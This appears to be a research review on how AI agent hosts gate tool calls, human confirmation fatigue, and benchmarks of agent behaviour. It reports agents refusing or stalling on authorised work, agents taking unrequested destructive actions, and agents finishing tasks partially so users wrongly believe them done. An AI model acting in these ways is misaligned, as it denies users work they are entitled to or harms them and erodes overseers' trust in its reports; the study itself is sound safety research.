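Because servers provide so little confirmation, the host's default matters a great deal. The researchers examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. An AI coding agent traced an ordinary MCP call through each host's code, and a second agent from another company agreed on all 20 hosts it checked. The researchers also ran seven hosts with a harmless test server that could delete notes. In all seven, the code reading was right about whether a person had to approve the deletion.

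| Hosts | Tool without labels | Tool labelled read-only | Tool labelled destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 hosts, including Cline, Goose, LibreChat and all 16 toolkits | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Gemini CLI, Zed and four others | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| VS Code | Asks | Runs | Asks |
| Codex CLI | Asks | Runs, unless also labelled destructive | Asks |
| Qwen Code | A language model decides | A language model decides | A language model decides |

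The table shows defaults for an ordinary call in an interactive session, and some hosts have exceptions. VS Code, for instance, also skips the prompt for servers that run in a sandbox. In 39 of the 41 hosts, a destructive label changed nothing, because the host either prompted the user regardless of the label or never prompted. MCP's rule that a missing label means "possibly destructive" therefore has no effect in most of these hosts.

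Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, follows the labels most closely. It runs a tool without approval if the tool is labelled as read-only and non-destructive, or as non-destructive and not reaching outside systems. Otherwise, it asks first. It would ask before running the imaginary `tidy_folder` tool if the tool had no labels, or if its developer had set only `destructiveHint: false`, because that leaves open whether the tool reaches outside systems. When labels contradict each other, Codex follows the more worrying one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a tool labelled destructive always needs approval, even if it is also labelled read-only.

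VS Code used to ask users for approval more often. In June 2025, Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported that its agent asked before every tool call by default, and that an experimental setting approved all calls automatically. Microsoft warned that with this setting users could no longer cancel potentially destructive actions. VS Code's guide *Use tools with agents* also distinguishes making a tool available from approving its calls. A user who adds `tidy_folder` to a session, or even names it in a request, has not yet agreed to what it will do.

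A strict default amounts to a refusal when no user is there to approve the call. In the researchers' test, Codex CLI blocked the deletion when they ran it without an interactive user. Refusing is safe, but it can also block harmless work. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a user complained that Codex had cancelled calls to a tool that only read data. A tool that searched OpenAI's own documentation failed in the same way. The user's tool worked only under the full-access setting, which removes the sandbox. This is one person's report about a test version, but it shows how a default that blocks too much can push people to turn off protection.

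### What prompting for every unlabelled tool would change

The researchers then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and checked whether anyone would have to approve a call under default settings. For the 25 applications, no approval was required in 60.7% of pairs.

The unapproved share depends almost entirely on which hosts are counted. Sixteen of the 25 applications, or 64%, have no approval step. The servers ask the user or refuse in only 3.3% of all pairs, which leaves 60.7% unapproved. Counting all 41 hosts, including the toolkits, raises the share to 74.9%. Counting the 25 applications plus seven closed-source ones, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers it to 47.5%, though the researchers had to rely on documentation instead of code for those seven.

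The study then estimates what would happen if the defaults changed. Its harmless tools are those that the search program flagged as suspicious but the models judged not to be destructive.

| Default for the 25 applications | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless flagged pairs that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
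| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions would achieve little, because few servers ask any. Making servers refuse would prevent every unapproved call, but most destructive tools would then stop working in most applications. A server can't detect whether the host has already asked the user, so it would refuse some calls the user had just approved.

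The third row is the pessimistic default, with "safe" meaning labelled read-only or non-destructive. It cuts the unapproved share from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools falsely labelled as safe. The true remainder is probably larger. Counting the destructive tools that the search program missed raises it to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. A host could catch some more of these tools by skipping the prompt only for tools labelled read-only, but it would then also prompt for every tool that merely adds something.

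However, the pessimistic default also raises the share of harmless flagged pairs in which the user gets a question from 32.5% to 82.6%. The base rate allows a rough estimate for 1,000 tools, of which about 210 would be destructive and 790 harmless. Averaged over the 25 applications, the new default would reduce the number of destructive tools that run unapproved from about 127 to 11, but raise the number of harmless tools that trigger a prompt from about 257 to 653. For each destructive tool it stopped from running unapproved, it would add prompts for about 3.4 harmless ones.

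The true ratio could be lower or higher than 3.4 to one. The 82.6% applies to harmless tools that look suspicious, and plainly harmless ones may be more likely to have a read-only label, which would mean fewer extra prompts. But the study counts pairs of tools and hosts, while users may be prompted on every call. If an agent looks up the weather or searches a folder fifty times for every file it deletes, prompts for harmless calls would outnumber useful ones by much more than 3.4 to one. An "always allow" button, which the study leaves out, would reduce the repeated prompts.

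The drop from 60.7% to 5.4% also doesn't measure whether people read the prompts, as the researchers acknowledge. If harm is spread evenly over the pairs and reviewers catch every harmful call, the new default would prevent 91% of the damage that calls made without approval now cause. With the 13.6% catch rate from the dollar example, it would prevent about 12%. Only the catch rate differs between these estimates, so most of the uncertainty about the new default's value comes from the reviewers.

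Some of the benefit also has little to do with unknown effects. The new default would make hosts ask about tools openly labelled destructive, but a host with a trusting default could do that too. By the study's estimate, about 70% of destructive tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step, so a host that relied on labels alone would miss at least those. A trusting host could catch more by having the model read names and descriptions, which would presumably be enough to identify that a tool called `delete_contact` deletes contacts. Pessimism would then add protection only against destructive tools whose descriptions hide what they do, and the study did not count those.

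### Which way should a mistake fall?

Even without exact numbers, there is an old argument for making caution the default. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) argues for "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it, instead of allowing access unless a rule forbids it. Designers will forget rules under either approach, but the omission is easier to notice when the system refuses by default, because a legitimate user who is blocked will complain and get the rule added. When the system allows access by default, everything seems to work despite the missing rule, and an intruder may be the first to notice it.

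By the same reasoning, a pessimistic default gives developers an incentive to add missing labels that a trusting default doesn't. If a developer forgets to label `get_weather` as read-only, the pessimistic default causes a pointless prompt, which annoyed users have a reason to report. But a developer who forgets to label `tidy_folder` as destructive hears nothing under a trusting default until somebody loses files.

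The argument is weaker for prompts than for the access rules that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. Their default is to refuse, which works whether or not anyone pays attention, while a prompt depends on the person who answers it. People can also respond to a wrong refusal by turning the protection off, as the Codex user did by switching to full access, and then the visible mistake doesn't lead to a better rule. Refusing without a prompt would be closer to the original principle, but if servers did this, 71% of destructive pairs would stop working.

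Toolkit makers have a different objection: approval isn't their job. None of the 16 toolkits prompts for approval by default, and *When Neither Side Confirms* describes this as a deliberate choice to leave approval to the developers who build applications with them. Seven have an approval option that a developer can switch on, five more let the developer insert a check before each call, and four have neither. There is a good case for this division of labour, because only the application's developer knows whether the toolkit will be used in a chat program with a person at the screen or in an overnight job on a server, where a built-in prompt would be useless.

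Server developers often leave it to others to ask for confirmation, too. One mapping server skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its instructions. A server for managing computer clusters proceeds by default when the host can't relay its request for confirmation. Each decision is reasonable if somebody else asks, but if a server like these is connected to an agent built with a toolkit whose approval option nobody switched on, it will carry out deletions that nobody approved.

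A toolkit could leave the choice to developers and still fail safely by refusing to run unlabelled or destructive tools until the developer had either set up an approval step or declared that none was needed. A developer who forgot would find out on the first test run, when the agent couldn't call those tools. For servers, the researchers propose an addition to MCP that would let a host declare that it obtains human approval. A server could then refuse to run these tools only when the host hadn't made that declaration, though it couldn't check whether the declaration was true.

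## Do people still read the prompts, and what do they do to avoid them?

The 13.6% catch rate that the earlier examples used for people answering prompts was measured in an experiment with a coding agent's shell commands. Most other evidence on how people respond to prompts also concerns commands, code or browser warnings, and hardly any concerns unlabeled MCP tools. The difference matters because a person can read a whole command before approving it, while a prompt for `tidy_folder` may show little more than the tool's name and arguments.

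### How approving becomes a habit

Even conscientious people can develop confirmation fatigue. Suppose one prompt in 500 is for a call that the user should refuse. A developer who approves the first hundred without reading them has an 82% chance of making no mistakes and finishes sooner than a colleague who reads them all, so nothing corrects the habit until it causes damage.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee said that reviewing permission requests defeats the point of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the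 true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on themselves.

### Browser warnings

Web browsers had this problem long before AI agents did. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Many security experts at the time believed that users ignored such warnings. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the page.

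| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The first two kinds relied on a list of dangerous sites that was almost never wrong. Identity warnings can mean an attack, but often the server is just badly set up, so users had more reason to dismiss them.

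Akhawe and Felt could not fully explain why Chrome's identity warning did so much worse than Firefox's. Chrome gave users no way past the warning on some important sites, where people are probably most careful. Leaving those cases out of the data could account for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Chrome also repeated the warning at every visit, whereas Firefox could remember a user's exception, so Chrome's users may have grown tired of it. Consistent with that explanation, they clicked through the most common identity error faster and more often (82% of the time) than the rarer warning for expired certificates (57%).

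Making a warning harder to dismiss didn't obviously help. Chrome's warning about harmful software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often. Users also rarely looked for more information, clicking "Help me understand" in only 1.6% of Chrome's identity warnings. A host that wants a user to act on some fact about a tool should therefore put that fact in the prompt itself.

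A prompt for every unlabelled tool would be more like the identity warning than the warning about harmful software. Even when the tool is destructive, the prompt is usually a false alarm because the user does want the file deleted.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of whether people still notice a dangerous request. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

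The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each call before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised its catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier dollar example, where a prompt costs $1, asking about a completely unknown tool would save only $0.36 at the 17% catch rate and $0.11 at 5%. Asking about a tool known to be destructive would save $1.70 early in the session but only $0.50 later, which is less than the prompt costs.

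Tiredness during the session can't be the main problem, though, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. They may have brought the habit from earlier work, or failed to recognise the danger. Asking less often might keep similar people catching about 17% of dangerous commands, far below the reviewer in the fatigue example, who caught everything at the start of the day. Some of the drop to 5% may also have occurred because testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts. The article doesn't mention choosing the moment of the swap at random.

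### Would people with something to lose do better?

The dangerous command could not have damaged anything the testers owned. Browser research had the same problem. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study in which 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox identity warning, but they measured a rate of 33% in everyday use for a slightly newer version. In the laboratory study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. In another experiment, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did.

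A similar bias would mean that the 13.6% catch rate underestimates how often real users catch dangerous commands. If they caught three times as many, their rate would be about 41%. That is still below the 48% needed for asking about a completely unknown tool to break even in the dollar example, but it is more than enough to justify asking about a tool known to be destructive.

The testers also saw only one dangerous command per session, and people seem to do better when harmful requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people who were asked to approve each action of a simulated assistant stopped 59.6% of its overreach, more than people who set rules in advance. But 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, and the study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for approving to become a habit. A working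 day with a coding agent is probably closer to Anthropic's sessions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, where users did have something to lose. A model graded sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. It found harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This suggests that manual approval misses serious mistakes in real work too, but the comparison wasn't controlled. People who chose the automated reviewer may have been doing different work, and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

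Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study while making the automated reviewer the default for many of its customers, and in the same article it promotes the reviewer as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic was more reserved in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for somebody who approves every action carefully. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepted that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour, but noted that the automated reviewer still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If an independent group repeated the experiment with people working on their own projects, the results would be much stronger evidence about real users.

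### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. If one call in 500 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.2% of calls. Real users refuse 3%, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach, and we can't tell from the approval rate whether the dangerous calls are among those they refuse. The swapped command is better evidence because the researchers knew the right answer.

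Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan covers a whole piece of work, and a user may be able to judge it without decoding a command. The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that the same people read more closely when a request seems worth reading. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean they want a different design, so the gap doesn't measure attention.

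Code review raises the same question. In *Habituation at the Gate*, the approval rate for agents' code rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last. The rise followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the date. If the agents had simply improved, approvals should have risen over time for new and experienced reviewers alike. Reviewers also weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. Both findings fit habituation, but the researchers had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that the extra trust was deserved.

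### How users switch the prompts off

Claude Code users can avoid prompts by writing an allow-rule, a setting that makes matching commands run without one. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows any command that starts the Python programming language. Both figures appear to be shares of all active users, and if so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

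A rule that lets an agent run Python without asking also lets it run programs that delete files or send them to a stranger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. Anyone who approves it without opening the file is in much the same position as an agent that calls an undocumented tool. The study examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had set the agent to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompts did not make the effects clear. The study counted only cases where something went wrong, so its figures don't give the risk per session.

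Users can also turn off prompts entirely. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some of them may be acting sensibly, because running without checks carries little risk inside a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions ran in such a sandbox.

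The button that stops repeated prompts often grants more than people intend. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study with 16 participants, 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The researchers compared a narrower button of their own with the ordinary one, which gave the tool unrestricted permission. Someone who clicked the ordinary button to let `tidy_folder` sort a folder of screenshots would also have approved its later use on the reports. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval methods, says that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts.

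A strict default can therefore leave people with less protection than a moderate one. Suppose a host asks before every command, and a user who is tired of approving test runs adds a rule that allows all Python commands. A Python script could then empty the reports folder without a prompt. A more moderate host would run the tests without a prompt and ask only about commands that could delete files or reach outside the project. The user would have less reason to add the rule and would still have a chance to stop the deletion.

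A rough comparison using Anthropic's figures suggests that a moderate default can protect people better than a strict one that many of them switch off. If 48% of users have rules broad enough to let every harmful command through, and the rest catch 5% because they see so many prompts, the strict default stops 2.6% of harmful commands. If nobody wrote broad rules under a moderate default and users caught 17% of the harmful commands it asked about, it would stop more by asking about at least 16% of them. If the catch rate were the same under both defaults, it would have to ask about just over half. These assumptions favour the moderate default, since some people would write broad rules anyway, and a broad rule for Python wouldn't let every harmful command through.

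### When developers look closely

How closely people read a prompt also depends on what the agent requests. Salerno and colleagues surveyed people about how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer.

| What respondents said they do | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
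| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Take more care at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

In the first row, nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, where testers caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. People may overestimate their own care, and the survey drew respondents from professional contacts and online communities, which may attract people with strong views about permissions. The answers are better evidence of what people think deserves attention than of how carefully they read.

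People also pay less attention for reasons unrelated to the request. One interviewee had three hours to deliver something and decided "I'm not going to read anything", though the deadline didn't make the agent's commands any safer. Three others relaxed when the agent ran in a controlled environment, which is reasonable if the environment actually contains the damage.

These habits suit a host that asks mainly about deletions, other changes and surprises. Users may also read a prompt about an undocumented tool more closely than one about the hundredth test run, because the request is unfamiliar. One interviewee reported reading more carefully when something was unfamiliar. That advantage would presumably fade if the host asked about every unlabelled tool, since unfamiliar names would then become routine.

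Fatigue also makes a user's past answers a poor guide to what that user wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a system that learned from them could turn a tired person's clicks into a permanent rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the work. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected the refusals. When a user refuses a call to `tidy_folder`, the agent needs to know whether the user means "don't use this tool" or "leave these files alone".

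### Prompts that state the consequence

In the browser study, some warnings worked much better than others, and the same seems to be true of prompts from agents. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested requests that could look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a short prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

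The researchers divided 80 volunteers equally among four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
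| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only rearranged that information and may have had no effect, because the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero.

Better prompts cost more, so a host has to choose where to use them. Participants took 17 seconds longer with the prompt that stated the consequence than with the short description, which is worth about $0.28 at $60 an hour. They also refused about 6% more of the safe requests, which costs $1.17 per prompt if a successful call is worth $20. The catch rate rose by 31 percentage points. In the dollar example, that would prevent a further $3.08 of damage per call to a tool known to be destructive, but only $0.65 per call to a completely unknown one. The longer prompt would therefore pay for itself only with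 the destructive tool.

The catch rates would probably be lower in practice, since few real requests are unsafe, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. Undocumented tools pose a more basic problem, because a prompt can't describe an unknown consequence. Hossain and colleagues' system separates "unknown" from "violation", and they suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a description of the missing evidence. For `tidy_folder`, the prompt could state that it's unclear whether the tool archives files or permanently deletes them. A user who knows that the reports have no backup could act on that warning, but the experiment didn't test how people respond to such a prompt.

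## How often do agents hold back when they should act?

Even if the host never prompts the user, a model can decide for itself to ask, refuse or stop, and so may do too little. Holding back is over-caution if the action was safe and the user had authorised it. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure over-caution, but most make clear what each tool or action does, so they mainly test whether a model knows what it is allowed to do. Of these, only ClawsBench removes the documentation.

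### Four ways to do too little

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive last year's reports and tell the team where they are. An over-cautious agent might ask for permission the user has already given. It might refuse because the reports contain financial data. It might give up because the file names don't show which reports are from last year, without opening any of them. Or it might archive the reports but never tell the team.

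In the earlier examples, a needless question uses about a dollar's worth of attention, and it delays the task if nobody is there to answer. One reply isn't always enough to get the agent to act. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) continued 227 simulated tasks in which an agent had stopped to ask something, and always told it to go ahead. When the agent had simply asked for permission, it then acted 97.5% of the time. But nearly half of the questions offered alternatives, asked about timing, or combined a request for permission with a request for facts. A plain "yes" led to action after 33% of the questions about timing and 75% of the combined requests.

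When an agent refuses a task, the user loses the task's whole value but at least knows about the refusal. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 runs in which GPT-5.4 refused to work after a simulated service returned the warning "Authentication is disabled". The refusals happened in OpenClaw, a host that works with models from different companies. In Codex, the same model received the same warning and continued working.

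Giving up early is harder to notice. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) included 175 cases in which the agent should run checks to find out why no action was needed, and then take none. Across ten combinations of model and host, agents stopped before finishing the checks in 22 to 63% of runs. Stopping early did no damage in these cases, but an agent with this habit would also stop when the remaining checks would have shown that the action was fine.

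Finishing only part of a task can be the most harmful form of holding back, because the user may believe the work is done. If an agent refunds a duplicate charge but doesn't tell the customer, the customer may complain again and receive a second refund. In Lin and colleagues' tasks with several actions, agents completed some but not all of the work in 10 to 33% of runs. These figures and those for giving up early are upper limits on over-caution, since an agent may also stop because it has lost track of the task.

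### What people would have done

To judge whether an agent is over-cautious, someone must first decide when it should act. For DelegationBench, three computer science students labelled 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. They chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. At least two students agreed on 149 scenarios. In those, the majority chose to act in 69, ask for permission in 71, ask for a fact in eight and refuse in one.

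Pochampally then gave the scenarios to ten models, five times each. The models saw the proposed action as a complete tool call, including details such as whether a file would go to the Trash. The results are therefore about permission, and we can learn little from them about tools with unknown effects.

| Model | Held back when the annotators would act | Acted when the annotators would not |
|---|---|---|
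| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22.0% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23.5% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.8% | 58.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 26.7% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 29.0% | 20.2% |

All but one of the models acted too freely more often than they wrongly held back. The two errors trade off to some extent. Flash-Lite wrongly held back about 10 percentage points more often than Sol, but acted against the annotators' judgment 35 points less often. Better judgment can reduce both errors, though, since Claude Sonnet 5 made each less often than GPT-OSS-20B.

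The annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. When two of them agreed on whether to act, the third disagreed 10 to 18% of the time. A model that differs from the majority in a fifth of cases may therefore not be much more cautious than a reasonable person.

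Some of the measured over-caution seems sensible. In 12 scenarios, the proposed action goes beyond what the user requested. The annotators would have acted in eight of the 12, while the models seldom did. In one of those eight, the user asks only for a review of tomorrow's calendar, and the proposed action moves a meeting. Moving it would presumably count as a mistake in AuthorizationBench, which measured overreach. In three other scenarios, the instruction left out a necessary fact. The annotators would have gone ahead anyway, but every model asked for the fact every time.

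These 11 scenarios account for roughly 12 to 16 percentage points of each model's rate of holding back. Without them, the rates would range from about 4 to 17% instead of 19 to 29%. DelegationBench is better evidence that models and people disagree about when an agent should ask than that models ask too often.

### Reversibility and stakes

Most of the scenarios come in 48 matched pairs, which are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or permanently deletes it. The table shows how much less often the models and the annotators would act when a feature changed.

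| Change within the pair | Drop for the ten models, in points | Drop for the annotators' majority, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user didn't ask for the action | 78 to 100 | 8 |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65 | 10 |
| Nobody can undo the action | 17 to 63 | 10 |
| Other people will see the result | −2 to 17 | 0 |

The models treated the limits of the request almost as a fixed rule, but their reactions to stakes and reversibility varied widely. The estimates for stakes and reversibility are shaky because each rests on 12 pairs from only three kinds of situation, and 13 of the 24 pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When only the pairs that changed nothing else are counted, the effect of higher stakes falls from 42 points to 12 for Sol and rises from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The annotators' small reaction to stakes is also misleading, because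 they would have acted in only 10% of the low-stakes versions and so had little room to become more careful.

An agent can't tell whether an undocumented tool's effects can be undone. `tidy_folder` might move files to the Trash or destroy them. These results suggest that if a pessimistic default made a model treat the call as irreversible, it would go ahead 17 to 63 points less often than if it knew the user could restore the files. That caution would be right if the tool destroyed files and excessive if it didn't. The reversibility pairs don't test how models behave when the description leaves the question open.

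A high overall score doesn't show that a model responds to these differences. Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, yet in all 12 pairs where the stakes rose, it was just as willing to act. Pochampally also wrote a rule that searches for 29 words and phrases associated with risk or missing information. It agreed with the annotators on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models, but changed its answer in only nine of the 48 pairs. A host that sorted tools by alarming words could likewise score well and still miss the difference between two kinds of deletion.

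### Authorised work that looks risky

Other benchmarks state more clearly what the agent may do, which leaves less doubt about the right answer. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) includes four versions of each task, all using the same tools. One is ordinary and harmless, one looks risky but is authorised, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. The study ran 1,000 of these sets with 17 combinations of model and host. The table shows results for five of the models on the two misleading versions.

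| Model | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky | Blocked forbidden tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 failed to complete 71% of the authorised tasks that looked risky, but some of those failures may reflect a lack of skill rather than too much caution. Comparing the two Qwen models helps to separate these causes. The "uncensored" version, presumably altered to refuse less, completed 90% of the tasks, so a model of that size can do most of them, and caution probably explains much of the original version's lower score. However, the uncensored version also let through about a third of the forbidden tasks.

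The trade-off is sometimes smaller. Kimi K3 completed twice as many of these authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 and blocked the same share of forbidden ones. Completion also depends on the host. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1% of the authorised tasks in Codex and 36.6% in OpenClaw, which instructs the model to keep using its tools until the task is done. It blocked about 99% of the forbidden tasks in both.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested single decisions instead of whole tasks. Each of its 106 scenarios stops just before an action at work, such as sending a payment, and supplies the evidence needed to decide whether to proceed. Across 30 models and settings, models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of unsafe ones. The rate of wrongly held actions was 19.4% without 17 scenarios whose prompts contained an automatically generated risk flag, and 41.1%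 when the researchers labelled scenarios by the majority view of three independent raters.

Some scenarios reverse the facts of a well-known incident. In one incident, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal check has found unlawful, and all 30 models and settings correctly held the notices. In the reversed version, the agent is about to send one notice, and signed checks confirm that the debt and the procedure are lawful, but 24 of the 30 still held it. Accuracy was 98.5% on the incidents and 63.8% on the 13 reversed versions, so the models seem to have reacted partly to the resemblance between them. A model might likewise avoid a tool called `delete_cache` because of its name, even if its description made clear that it removed only temporary files.

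SteerBench-Work counts both asking and refusing as holding, but refusing can cost the user much more. Suppose an agent with these error rates made the 10,000 calls in the first dollar example, about four of which would each do $5,000 of damage. It would hold about 2,800 harmless calls and nearly all the harmful ones. If it refused them all, the user would lose about $56,000 of useful work, at $20 a call, to avoid $21,000 of damage. If it asked instead, the questions would cost $2,800, and even a reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate would prevent about that much damage. Everyday calls rarely look as alarming as the benchmark's, so an agent would probably hold fewer of them.

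Longer tasks give an agent more chances to stop. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) used simulated tasks averaging 14.7 turns. It counted an over-refusal when an agent needlessly refused or imposed a restriction that seriously impaired legitimate work. Preliminary rates for 13 models ranged from 7 to 33%. If models wrongly held 28.1% of all authorised steps, a task with only five such steps would have an 81% chance of at least one hold. Models therefore seem to hold back much less often on ordinary steps, although *BLINDSPOT* may not count a question that the user quickly answers.

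In BLINDSPOT, the models that refused too much often also did more harm. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both over-refusal (7%) and unsafe completion (2%), while Mistral Large 3 had the highest (33% and 58%). Much of the over-caution in these tasks therefore looks like poor judgment rather than a necessary part of being safe. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026) also found that planting false warnings can make agents stop legitimate work, especially agents told to put caution first.

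### Judging an action and carrying it out

A model that says it would ask the user may not do so when it has a task to finish. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with 15 simulated tools and no longer showed the proposed action. All ten models asked the user less often in these tasks than they had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. Sol's rate fell the least, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

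Pochampally leaves the cause open, because several things changed at once. The judging prompt focuses on permission. The task prompt never mentions it, though it does let the model ask questions. The model also has to work out an action itself, so it could avoid the need to ask by choosing a safer one, such as the Trash instead of permanent deletion. Such substitutions probably explain little of the drop, because two reviewers who checked a sample of the calls estimated that 94 to 96% had the same effect as the original action.

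How often a model approves an action doesn't always match how often it takes it. On the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, Flash-Lite approved the proposed action in 45.5% of judgments but called the tool in 81.4% of tasks. Sol approved 72.4% and called the tool in 64.8%. A judgment test would therefore make Flash-Lite look much more cautious than it is in practice, but it wouldn't do this for Sol. The form of the question can also affect approval. Across five equivalent versions, the share of actions approved varied by 4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 53 for GPT-OSS-20B.

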